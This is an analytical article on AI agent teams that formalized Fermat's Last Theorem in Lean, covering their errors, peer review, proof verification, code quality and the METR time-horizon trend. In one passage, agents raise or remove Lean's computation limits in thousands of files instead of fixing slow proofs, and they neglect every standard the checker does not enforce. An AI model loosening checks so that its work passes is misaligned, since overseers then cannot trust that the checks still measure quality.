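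Any agent could still look up in a shared database which tasks were taken and what the others had finished. People also had to get the setup right first. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and Martin says that more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. As in August, the successful run came after people had dealt with a failure in the system around the agents, and "without steering" describes only the 28.7 hours.

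The evidence about Peng's instructions is weaker. In the repeat, the thousand agents finished without anyone telling them to speed up work on Mazur's theorem. But they started with a list of 59 milestones, which gave them some of the guidance a researcher would provide by identifying the intermediate results that mattered. The repeat shows that a team of agents can manage without a researcher's comments during the run if it starts with a good list, but not that the team could have written the list itself.

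### Why the comparison is not clean

The plan may have saved the agents more work than the comments did. Buzzard had expected the definitions to be the hard part of formalizing this proof, and the repeat gave agents the definitions that its 60 statements needed. In August, the agents had to write these definitions themselves, then find and fix the statements that were false as written. The statements given to the agents in the repeat almost certainly came out of that process, so the agents could trust them.

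Still, the August proof contained 29,511 theorems, or nearly 500 for each of the 60 statements, and the new team wrote an average of about 30,000 lines of Lean per statement. The agents therefore had to fill very large gaps between milestones on their own, including writing any further definitions they needed. It is harder to say how much the 47 lemmas contributed. A lemma near the bottom of the August graph might have a proof of a few lines, while one near the top might depend on thousands of other theorems.

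The model had changed too. Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which would shorten the run even if the model were no better at mathematics, though it probably is. 新智元 reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for more everyday work, completed only 26% of the task in 18 hours and then got stuck. If Opus 5.5 had the same tools and plan, they were not enough by themselves, and much of the credit for the repeat belongs to Fable 5.2. But the figure is second-hand, and the article gets the starting material wrong and doesn't give the number of agents Opus 5.5 had. Opus 5.5 also didn't write the August proof, so it would be more useful to test the August model on the new harness, or Fable 5.2 on Prove2Me.

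Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has done this kind of experiment on another task. To see how well groups of agents coordinate, it had several groups each spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and it varied the model generation, the number of agents and the prompt. One prompt only told the agents to form teams and work together, while another specified which teams to form. Variations like these let researchers begin to tell what each factor contributes. The two Fermat runs, however, differed in the model, the number of agents, the harness, the division of roles and the starting material all at once.

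The model may also have seen the earlier proof during training. Anthropic had the finished proof from the middle of August, put it on GitHub in early September and published the repeat on November 9. An early version of Fable 5.2 could therefore have trained on the proof, discussions of it or records of the run. Cutting off the internet stops agents from downloading the repository, but not from using what the model already remembers. The agents are very unlikely to have recited the August proof, given its size and how much shorter theirs is. But they might have remembered something more useful, such as which definitions work well in Lean or how to break up Ribet's argument. A training cutoff before August 17 would rule this out. Otherwise, a reasonable first check would be to search the two proofs for matching lemmas and unusual definitions, after excluding those that Anthropic supplied.

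The 100-agent runs that stopped for lack of memory or disk space are weak evidence about Claude's ability, since a team of people would also fail if their computers kept crashing. But they do show that Anthropic tried the task repeatedly before the result it announced. One success with 1,000 agents, published on the day the company launched the model, shows that a team of that size can finish the proof. To estimate how likely another such team would be to finish, readers would need to know how many runs of that size Anthropic started and how the others ended.

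## How often did the agents go wrong, and what caught their mistakes?

Anthropic has not published an error rate for the August run, but it has published about forty excerpts from the agents' reasoning and updates. Many show an agent making or finding a mistake. The mistakes are of three kinds: proofs that don't compile, statements that are false or useless as written, and bad estimates or plans. Lean rejects a broken proof as soon as an agent tries to compile it, but it accepts any well-formed statement, even a false one, and doesn't check plans. The agents had to find bad statements and plans by reviewing one another's work, or by failing at a proof and working out why.

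### Proofs that do not compile

On the evening of the ninth day, a Lean file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors on four lines. The agent worked out that the short name `Gamma` could refer in Mathlib to either the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers, or a family of matrix groups used to define modular forms. It decided to use a different notation or write out the full name, `CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma`. The mistake did no lasting harm because the file could not compile until the agent fixed it.

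Errors of reasoning also show up when an agent tries to write the argument in Lean, because a wrong sign or a forgotten case leaves a step that the kernel won't accept. Ordinary papers don't get this check. Buzzard notes on Xena that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half with Lean code, and that three of those without it have already been retracted because of a sign error.

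Nobody has published the number of proofs the platform rejected in August. One agent's report highlighted that a 7,300-line proof was accepted on the first try, so long proofs probably failed at first quite often. Those failures used tokens but put nothing false into the final proof.

### Statements that are false or useless

A false statement can do more damage, because other agents may build on it before anyone finds the fault. A failed proof attempt is only weak evidence that a statement is false, because agents also fail to prove statements that are true but hard.

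Other statements are true but useless, because nothing satisfies their hypotheses. Lean will accept a proof that every odd multiple of 4 is a perfect square, for example, because there are no odd multiples of 4. Mathematicians call such statements vacuous. On the seventh day, an agent noticed that a statement covering every whole number i was vacuous unless p − 1 divides 2i, because its hypotheses could not hold for any other i.

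A statement can also assume part of what it is supposed to prove. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for judging formalized statements, gives an example from Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. The task was Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. The submission represented the area as a number K, included a hypothesis about how the area splits into triangles, and correctly proved an identity about K, which is a different theorem from Brahmagupta's formula.

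Human experts make mistakes of this sort too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people wrote in Lean and other people reviewed. AI audits then found formalization mistakes in 11 of them. The audits also found that 7 of the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. FormalConjectures, a much larger collection, has merged 511 corrections for 3,604 statements. AI-written statements can be much worse. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Pauline Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43% of the proved statements matched their intended meaning.

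Automatic tests find few of these faults. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a review tool that looks for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unnecessary hypotheses. Its tests for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements in a test set, and 45 of those flags were correct. But the tests found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original text, so a reviewer can find them only by comparing the Lean with that text.

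The Fermat agents had an easier task than these figures suggest, because most of their statements did not have to match a textbook. An intermediate theorem only had to be provable and strong enough for the theorems that used it. If an agent had posted something like the Brahmagupta submission, any proof that used it would have had to supply the missing facts about K, so another agent would have run into the gap.

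The finished proof also assumes nothing beyond Lean's axioms, so no false statement can remain in it as an unproved assumption. Projects that take published results as given lack this protection. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) warns that if one of its assumed results is false as formalized, its main theorems hold only vacuously. Checks on that project found one published statement that was wrong and one formalized statement that did not match its source.

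In the Fermat run, a bad intermediate statement could waste days of work or stop the project, but it could not make the final theorem false. Review was meant to find bad statements before agents spent time on them.

### How the agents reviewed one another

Anthropic says that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and that this caught several false statements early. For example, an excerpt from the second day shows an agent reviewing statements for a case of Mazur's torsion theorem that depends on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. Apart from a point at infinity, the only points on this curve with rational coordinates are supposed to be (5, 9) and (5, −10). The agent checked that both points lie on the curve by substituting their coordinates into the equation. When x is 5, the right-hand side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, and the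 left-hand side is 81 + 9 = 90 for the first point and 100 − 10 = 90 for the second.

This confirms that the two points are on the curve, but not that they are the only ones. For that, the agent relied on its memory of work by the number theorist John Cremona. Many of the reviews mix calculation and memory in this way, and the memory is less reliable.

On the eighth day, for example, an agent was checking a test case that depended on a "class number", which counts certain algebraic structures. Another agent had said the number was 2, but this one remembered it as 1. It also remembered a formula in which each structure contributes one divided by a whole number and the contributions add up to 5/12. A single structure can't contribute 5/12, so the number couldn't be 1. The agent went back and forth, decided at one point to "just trust" the other agent, and then remembered a separate reason why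 the answer is 2. (The formula allows this, since 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.) It reached the right answer, but a reviewer that trusts the agent it is checking won't catch that agent's mistakes.

Three other cases show what happened when a statement really was false.

At 10:10 am on the ninth day, an agent found that a statement labelled K1 was false as written. By 12:54 pm, the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch it belonged to. Anthropic doesn't explain what was wrong with K1. It also doesn't say how long the statement had been on the platform, so we can't tell from the excerpt how long the error went unnoticed.

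On the morning of the eleventh day, a reviewing agent passed a lemma that turned out to be false. Another agent calculated a specific case and found a counterexample. The reviewer admitted that it had "argued instead of computed" that case. Nobody had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma, so little work was lost.

**The evening of the eleventh day.** About an hour and a half before the agents finished, one of them objected to a lemma that another had passed. The reviewer's mistake was about when it is safe to cancel a multiplication from both sides of an equation. Angles around a circle give a simpler version of the problem:

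- Suppose that f and g are two rules that turn one angle into another, and that f(2x) = g(2x) for every angle x. Then f and g are the same rule, because every angle is double some other angle.
- Suppose instead that 2f(x) = 2g(x) for every x. Now f and g can differ. If f(x) is 10° and g(x) is 190°, doubling gives 20° in both cases, because 380° is the same angle as 20°.

The doubling comes before the rule in the first case and after it in the second. The reviewer had used an argument that works only when the multiplication comes first, but in the lemma it came last. When it rechecked, it saw that the lemma might still have been true if all the maps had respected addition. On the circle, two continuous rules that respect addition both send 0° to 0°, so they can't differ by 180° everywhere. But the lemma as written also allowed maps that shift every point by a fixed amount, and these make it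 false. The reviewer concluded that it had been "wrong on two counts" and decided to post a correction promptly.

The reviewer had marked the lemma as "true on its own" and given a reason. At 5:51 pm, about two and a half hours before this recheck, an agent had also tried to cancel on the wrong side in its own work, but it noticed and redid the calculation. All the agents ran on the same model, so they probably share some weaknesses, and agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Still, another agent caught the false lemma. In both cases on the eleventh day, the reviewer had accepted a general argument, and a specific example showed that the lemma was false.

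### Estimates and plans

On the third day, an agent wanted to use the claim that, for each function in a certain family, the denominators in its power series stay below some limit. Another agent said this was wrong. The first agent tested the function 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard modular function, and found that the denominators include higher and higher powers of the prime p. It gave up that approach but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true.

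Here are the estimates of time mentioned earlier, with one more for the final build:

| Work | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of Mazur's theorem, morning of day 5 | 1–3 weeks | finished that evening |
| The same work, about 3:30 pm | days to about a week | finished about six hours later |
| A step in the Langlands–Tunnell argument, day 10 | weeks | 2 hours and 16 minutes |
| Ribet's level lowering | months | finished within the eleven days |
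| A lemma about elliptic curves, day 4 | days | needed level lowering, which the agents rated at months |
| Building the whole proof as one Lean project | about a week | done within two days |

If "weeks" means two working weeks of 40 hours each, the estimate for the Langlands–Tunnell step was about 35 times too long.

The agents habitually estimated in human working time, but some of these errors also have more specific causes. Two estimates included work that turned out to be unnecessary. The agent on the Langlands–Tunnell step was able to reuse one of its own proofs. The estimate for the final build allowed a week for removing duplicates, but the released files still contain a great many, so the team evidently found a way to build the project without removing them.

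We can't work out the agents' average error from this table, because a step that took two hours instead of the predicted weeks is more likely to be excerpted than one that took three days, as predicted. It does show that an agent's own estimate is a poor measure of how long a task is.

### Waiting for the recheck

After the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, several agents called the moment historic, but some added that a recheck was still pending. One agent planned a careful reply in the team's chat "to prevent over-claiming to colleagues". An update posted at about the same time recommended saying "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", not "FLT is formalized".

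The caution was justified, because checking cards one at a time can miss a circular argument. If two cards' proofs relied on each other, both could pass separately even though neither was proved. The update listed circularity among the things the recheck had to rule out. The agents also knew that the first results were due the next morning, so any overclaim would soon have been exposed.

### The arithmetic of reliability

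The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, and a mistake in any one of them could break it. If nobody checked them and each had the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be (1 − p)²⁹⁵¹¹. For that to be one half, p would have to be about 2.3 in 100,000. A writer who got 999 theorems out of 1,000 right would make about 30 mistakes, and the chance of making none would be less than one in a trillion.

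A checker changes this, because an agent can throw away a failed attempt and try again. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds 30% of the time and that the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that 30 attempts in a row all fail is 0.7³⁰, or about 2.3 in 100,000. So an agent that can make up to 30 attempts at each step has the same even chance of finishing the proof as an unchecked writer who gets 99.998% of steps right. Real checkers can make mistakes, however. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a Lean bug that made a bogus short proof of the theorem look correct.

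| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts allowed per step for an even chance overall | Average attempts a step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 16 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 1.1 |

The 30% figure is an illustration, since nobody has published the real one. At that rate, most steps need only a few attempts, and the whole proof needs about 98,000. Allowing up to 42 attempts per step instead of 30 raises the chance of finishing from about 50% to 99%. A writer whose work wasn't checked would need an error rate of about 3 in 10 million to have the same 99% chance.

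This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, some statements are much harder than others, and an agent that has misunderstood a problem may make the same mistake each time. The agents can't prove a false statement however many times they try, so they needed review as well as retries.

Splitting a hard statement into easier ones can also make it more likely to be proved. Suppose an attempt at some theorem has only a 1% chance of success. Thirty attempts would then prove it about 26% of the time. If an agent can split it into three statements that each have a 30% chance per attempt, thirty attempts at each will prove all three more than 99.9% of the time. The split adds steps to the proof, but if a program checks each step, doubling the number of steps in the whole proof would require only about two more attempts per step at that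 success rate to keep the same odds. Without a checker, the writer would have to halve the error rate per step.

The agents also chose the steps as they went along. The 29,511 theorems are those left after they dropped false statements and split hard ones, not a fixed test on which they scored 100%. An agent that usually fails and one that usually succeeds could both have produced this proof, though the first would have needed more attempts. The finished proof is therefore very little evidence of how reliable a single attempt was.

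### What the excerpts leave out

Claude chose most of the excerpts because they were important or notable, so they can't show how common any kind of mistake was. Anthropic also shortened some of them and did not independently verify their mathematics. Some excerpts contain frank admissions of error, but most of those errors had done little damage by the time someone found them. The excerpts include no case of a false statement wasting two days of several agents' time, which would be just as informative. We don't know whether this never happened or nobody selected an example of it.

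Outside analysts have not filled this gap. Ullrich (2026), one of the designers of Lean 4, examined the released code soon after the announcement, but was studying its performance. Ullrich found that the median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. That difference reflects how Prove2Me divides up the work and doesn't measure how often the agents failed. Before publishing the finished proofs, Anthropic removed the comments in which agents had mixed mathematics with notes about their work. Those comments contained some of the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

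Prove2Me's records would be more useful. Posted statements are permanent, so the false versions should still be on the platform alongside their replacements. Anthropic could count how many statements the agents disproved or replaced, how long each had been posted, and how much work they had built on it. A count of rejected proofs would show how often attempts failed, but only if it included those the agents tested on their own machines before submitting.

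## How was the finished proof checked, and how good is it?

Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved without compiling the whole proof at once. To check one card's proof, it replaces each of the card's children with a stub that states the child and has `sorry` in place of its proof. If the card's proof compiles, the card follows from its children. The platform separately tracks in a database whether the children have been proved.

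Suppose one card states that 1 = 2 and another that 2 = 1. An agent can prove either one from the other by swapping the two sides. Both proofs compile because each is a correct deduction from the other card's stub, but both statements are false. Prove2Me should never mark either card as proved, since it marks a card only after the card's children are proved. But an ordinary database rule enforces that order, and Lean's kernel doesn't check the rule. A "Proved" mark was only as reliable as the database, so Anthropic checked the whole proof again without it.

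### The chain of checks

| When | Check | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Recompile all 29,511 cards outside the platform | A proof that the platform should have rejected |
| August 19 | Build everything as a single Lean project | Circular arguments, or pieces that don't fit together |
| August 19 | List the axioms behind the final theorem | A leftover `sorry` or an extra assumption |
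| August 19 | Derive Mathlib's own statement of the theorem | A final statement that isn't really Fermat's |
| Afterwards | Run comparator, which also replays the proof through Lean's kernel | An altered statement, or a theorem that got past the kernel |
| Afterwards | Run nanoda, a second kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel |

The August 18 recheck still went through the cards one at a time. The plan, which an agent had posted the night before, allowed each proof to use only Lean's three standard axioms and the children it had declared. The team would also confirm that the dependency graph had no loops and that every branch ended in complete proofs.

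Circular proofs are impossible within a single Lean project because a proof can use only theorems that the kernel has already accepted. The command `#print axioms` traces everything a theorem depends on and lists the axioms it uses. Anthropic set up the build to fail unless that list contained exactly Lean's three standard axioms.

The agents' final statement covers positive whole numbers and exponents of at least 3. Mathlib's version uses nonzero numbers, which is equivalent for natural numbers, so deriving one from the other is easy. The derivation is still a useful check because Mathlib's contributors wrote their version independently of the agents.

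Comparator does a stricter version of the same comparison. Leonardo de Moura gives a toy example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. A challenge file contains a definition of a number called `large` and a theorem that it is greater than 37, with `sorry` in place of both the value and the proof. A solution that sets `large` to 38 and proves the inequality passes. A solution that changed the 37 to a 7 would fail, because comparator checks that the solution proves the statement in the challenge. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the challenge file imported only Mathlib, so none of the agents' thousands of definitions could affect what its statement meant.

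Replaying the proof matters because Lean files can run programs while they compile. Commands such as `omega` depend on this, but a hostile or badly written program could in principle add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. Comparator rechecks the finished theorems in the kernel from scratch. Lean's *Comparator* page lists among the tool's requirements a sandboxing program and a program that exports proofs in a format separate checkers can read.

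Nanoda, one of those checkers, is a separately written version of Lean's kernel in Rust. Anthropic ran it with small published patches that made it faster without changing its logical rules, and it accepted every declaration in the proof.

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself, and reported on Xena that "it checks out". Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to explore the code. But the proof and the tools are public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test.

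### Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. Its engineers had found a flaw in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for proofs and a fast compiled version for running programs, and the two are supposed to agree. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, far past the end of the text, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire text.

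An ordinary proof can therefore show that the piece is empty. Lean also has a command called `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code and trusting the answer. The engineers could use it to show that the same piece was not empty. The two results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first release candidate for 4.34. Anthropic's proof has used versions 4.30 and 4.33, which both had the flaw. But each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom that records the trust placed in the compiler, and `#print axioms` lists this axiom alongside the standard three when run on the bogus proof. Anthropic's build would have failed on the extra axiom, so the agents' proof doesn't rely on this flaw.

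A bug in the kernel would be more worrying, because it might leave no such trace. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that people have recently found bugs in Lean that could let false proofs through. A bad Fermat proof could have passed because of such a bug only if nanoda had accepted the same bad step. That is unlikely because the two programs have separate code, although both would share any flaw in the rules they implement.

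Mathematicians already believed the theorem, so a fake proof would not be obvious from its conclusion, and somebody had to look at the code. The Next Web reports that Buzzard asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 flagged lines himself and found that they set up a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. He also said that OpenAI's models had reviewed the code of the Lean version used and found no bugs that would let a fake proof pass. The agent could have missed a suspicious line, but Buzzard has a better reason for thinking a trick extremely unlikely, which is that the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs. An agent that had found a way to prove anything would not have needed to write millions of lines about modular curves.

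### Narrower than the names suggest

The checks show that the final theorem is right, but they don't test whether the theorems underneath it are general enough for anyone else to use, and many are too specialised. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial College project and to explain what might keep it out of Mathlib. Claude pointed out that the proof's deep theorems cover only the cases it needs, and that its own documentation warns readers not to cite any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. For example, a number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem for some other curve can't take it directly from this code.

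The definitions are narrower too. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared selected parts of the code with the papers behind it. One AI agent reported the differences and a second challenged that report. The comparison found no mathematical errors, but some definitions differ from the usual ones, including the definition of the match between an elliptic curve and a modular form.

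The agents define that match by comparing numbers at each prime. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x² has five points modulo 2, counting one at infinity, so its number for the prime 2 is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. It also has five points modulo 3, so its number for 3 is 3 + 1 − 5 = −1. A modular form of level 11 begins q − 2q² − q³, and its coefficients for 2 and 3 are the same −2 and −1. Under the agents' definition, the curve is modular if the numbers match at every prime, apart from a few exceptional ones.

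Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define the same property geometrically. One of their equivalent conditions is that a certain modular curve maps onto the elliptic curve. Mathematicians know that the numerical and geometric definitions agree, but Asher did not find a proof of this in the code. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not need one, because its last step uses only the numerical definition. Anyone who wanted the map would first have to prove that the two definitions agree.

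Restricted definitions can't weaken the final theorem, because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. They made the agents' work easier, because each definition only had to be strong enough for one proof, while contributors to a library have to guess what other people will want to prove.

### Duplication and upkeep

Claude was just as blunt about duplication in the code. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. Most of this duplication comes from the way Prove2Me keeps cards separate.

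The project keeps theorem statements and proofs in separate files, which make up about 59,000 of its 60,474 files. Ullrich compares the total with Mathlib's 8,312. Over 900 of the project's files are longer than Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed.

Lean normally stops a proof that takes too much computation, so that authors improve slow proofs. About 11,700 of the agents' files set their own limits. Some of these limits are up to 2,000 times the default, and some files have no limit. Mathlib has five such exceptions. The agents could have rewritten their slow proofs, but raising the limit was easier and the platform accepted the result.

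These choices make the code slow to build and browse. A clean build took nearly six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours, and used 512 gigabytes of memory. An eight-core computer of the same speed would need about three days, and few such computers have that much memory. Even with a large machine, Buzzard found Lean sluggish when moving between files, and he preferred to read the web pages that Anthropic had generated from the code.

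The code also breaks easily. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) had to change, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. Lean's developers release new versions often, so the proof will need regular repairs to keep working with current software. These repairs, presumably made by Claude, were finished within about two weeks of the run, so a company with many agents may be able to manage upkeep that would exhaust a group of volunteers.

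All these figures come from Claude's judgement of its own work, but most are simple counts that anyone can repeat on the public code. Ullrich's file count differs from Claude's by one.

### What nobody asked the agents to do

The agents had to produce a proof that Lean would accept, and they succeeded completely. The code is far below Mathlib's standard in file length, explanations for outside readers and the generality of its theorems, none of which anyone required the agents to get right. Agents working for eleven days toward a target enforced by a program will apparently neglect almost everything else.

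This shows what the agents do by default, which may be well short of what they can do. A program could enforce several of Mathlib's rules. For example, Prove2Me could have rejected files over 1,500 lines, just as it rejects a `sorry`, and the agents would probably have split them. It would be much harder to write a program that rejects definitions number theorists won't find useful.

The proof is moderately readable. The published code lacks the agents' working comments, but Anthropic added a file that describes how strong each main result is. According to the documentation, the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics".

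### What mathematicians made of it

Buzzard was excited by the news, even though he thinks the proof teaches mathematicians almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was the last one left to formalize on a list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had kept for about twenty years as a test of formalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, Buzzard expects them to start checking new research as mathematicians produce it. He wants machines to go through the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with symmetry, and flag incomplete arguments. Some papers in his field rely on results "known to the experts" that may never have been written down, and formalization would show exactly what those papers assume.

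He also told Anthropic that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", because this proof has many layers that rest on one another. That is true inside the project, where thousands of theorems depend on earlier ones, but Claude's list of faults suggests that it is much less true for outsiders who want to build on the proof.

Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, wrote that the result shocked mathematicians, who had not expected it in the foreseeable future. But his account of their expectations is not very reliable, because he also thought Buzzard's project had begun only a few weeks before, although it was nearly two years old.

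Buzzard is carrying on, because his grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof, and Claude's code provides neither. As a Mathlib maintainer, he also knows how little of that code the library could take. The Next Web reports that Mathlib had about 3,000 proposed changes open, with more than 600 active in the review queue. Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Its policy is also that contributors should understand everything an AI has written for them, which would be hard with 13 million lines. Claude suggested that people could instead write new versions of the most useful parts, such as modular curves and Hecke algebras, using its files as a reference.

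Anthropic has reused 47 of the August lemmas by giving them to the agents in the thousand-agent repeat. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by jlebar (2026) pointed to a tutorial called `flt_for_human`, which begins with the Frey curve and appeared within a day or so of the announcement. The commenter thought the tutorial would have been hard to produce without the formal proof as an outline, because agents know a lot of mathematics but are less good at doing it.

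## Where does the run fall on the trend in task length?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date, and time horizons have risen exponentially since 2019. Nobody has the information needed to place the Fermat run on this chart. Neither the run's eleven days nor the years that people expected to spend on the same job would give the model's time horizon, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI works or how large a project it can contribute to.

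### How METR measures task length

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR warns in its list of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

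METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. These people know the field but not the particular project, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors.

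The model then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. A program scores the attempts, and people review any in which the model may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success p is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

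When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers the bracketed term in the exponent by as much as going from one year to two. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which is h × 2^(−1.39/β).

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the curve gives it a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task, 77% on a four-hour task and 23% on a 64-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

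The curve averages over tasks that differ a great deal. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend up to 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time is still 196 days, but it is 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

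| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

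The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the top of the estimate's interval is more than twelve times the bottom.

The interval is wide because METR has few tasks hard enough for recent models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

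METR released an update on November 20, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in an article on how quickly models are gaining the skills used in AI research and why those skills have become more difficult to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in the earlier chart as four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. The human times for the new tasks are also estimates, so adding longer tasks doesn't remove the problem of guessed lengths.

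For the models closest to the Fermat runs, METR has relied on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched alongside Fable 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic also supplied the evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and redacted most of what METR found most informative.

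*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, suggests that the trend's doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the post notes but could not test.

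METR assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian replaced this straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes METR's assumption fits fairly well, but only within the range of the data, so nobody knows how much harder a ten-year task is than a two-day one.

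### Why the run can't be plotted

A time horizon comes from many attempts at many tasks, while the August run is a single success, which a team with only a 5% chance of finishing could also have achieved. Several earlier attempts had failed. METR also adjusts the software around a model, called a harness, but it uses a small set of practice tasks and then scores the model on different ones. Anthropic changed its harness after failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, then reported a success on the same theorem. That is a sensible way to get a proof, but it would make the agents' measured success rate too high.

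There is also no human completion time to put on the chart, because METR needs people who have finished the same task, and nobody has formalized this proof by hand. The time would also depend heavily on who did it. Buzzard knows both Lean and the number theory, whereas an able programmer from METR's pool might need years of study before writing a correct definition of a modular curve. The subject matter also differs from that of METR's tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

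A harder problem is whether a proof produced by so many agents was one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could each take a few. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

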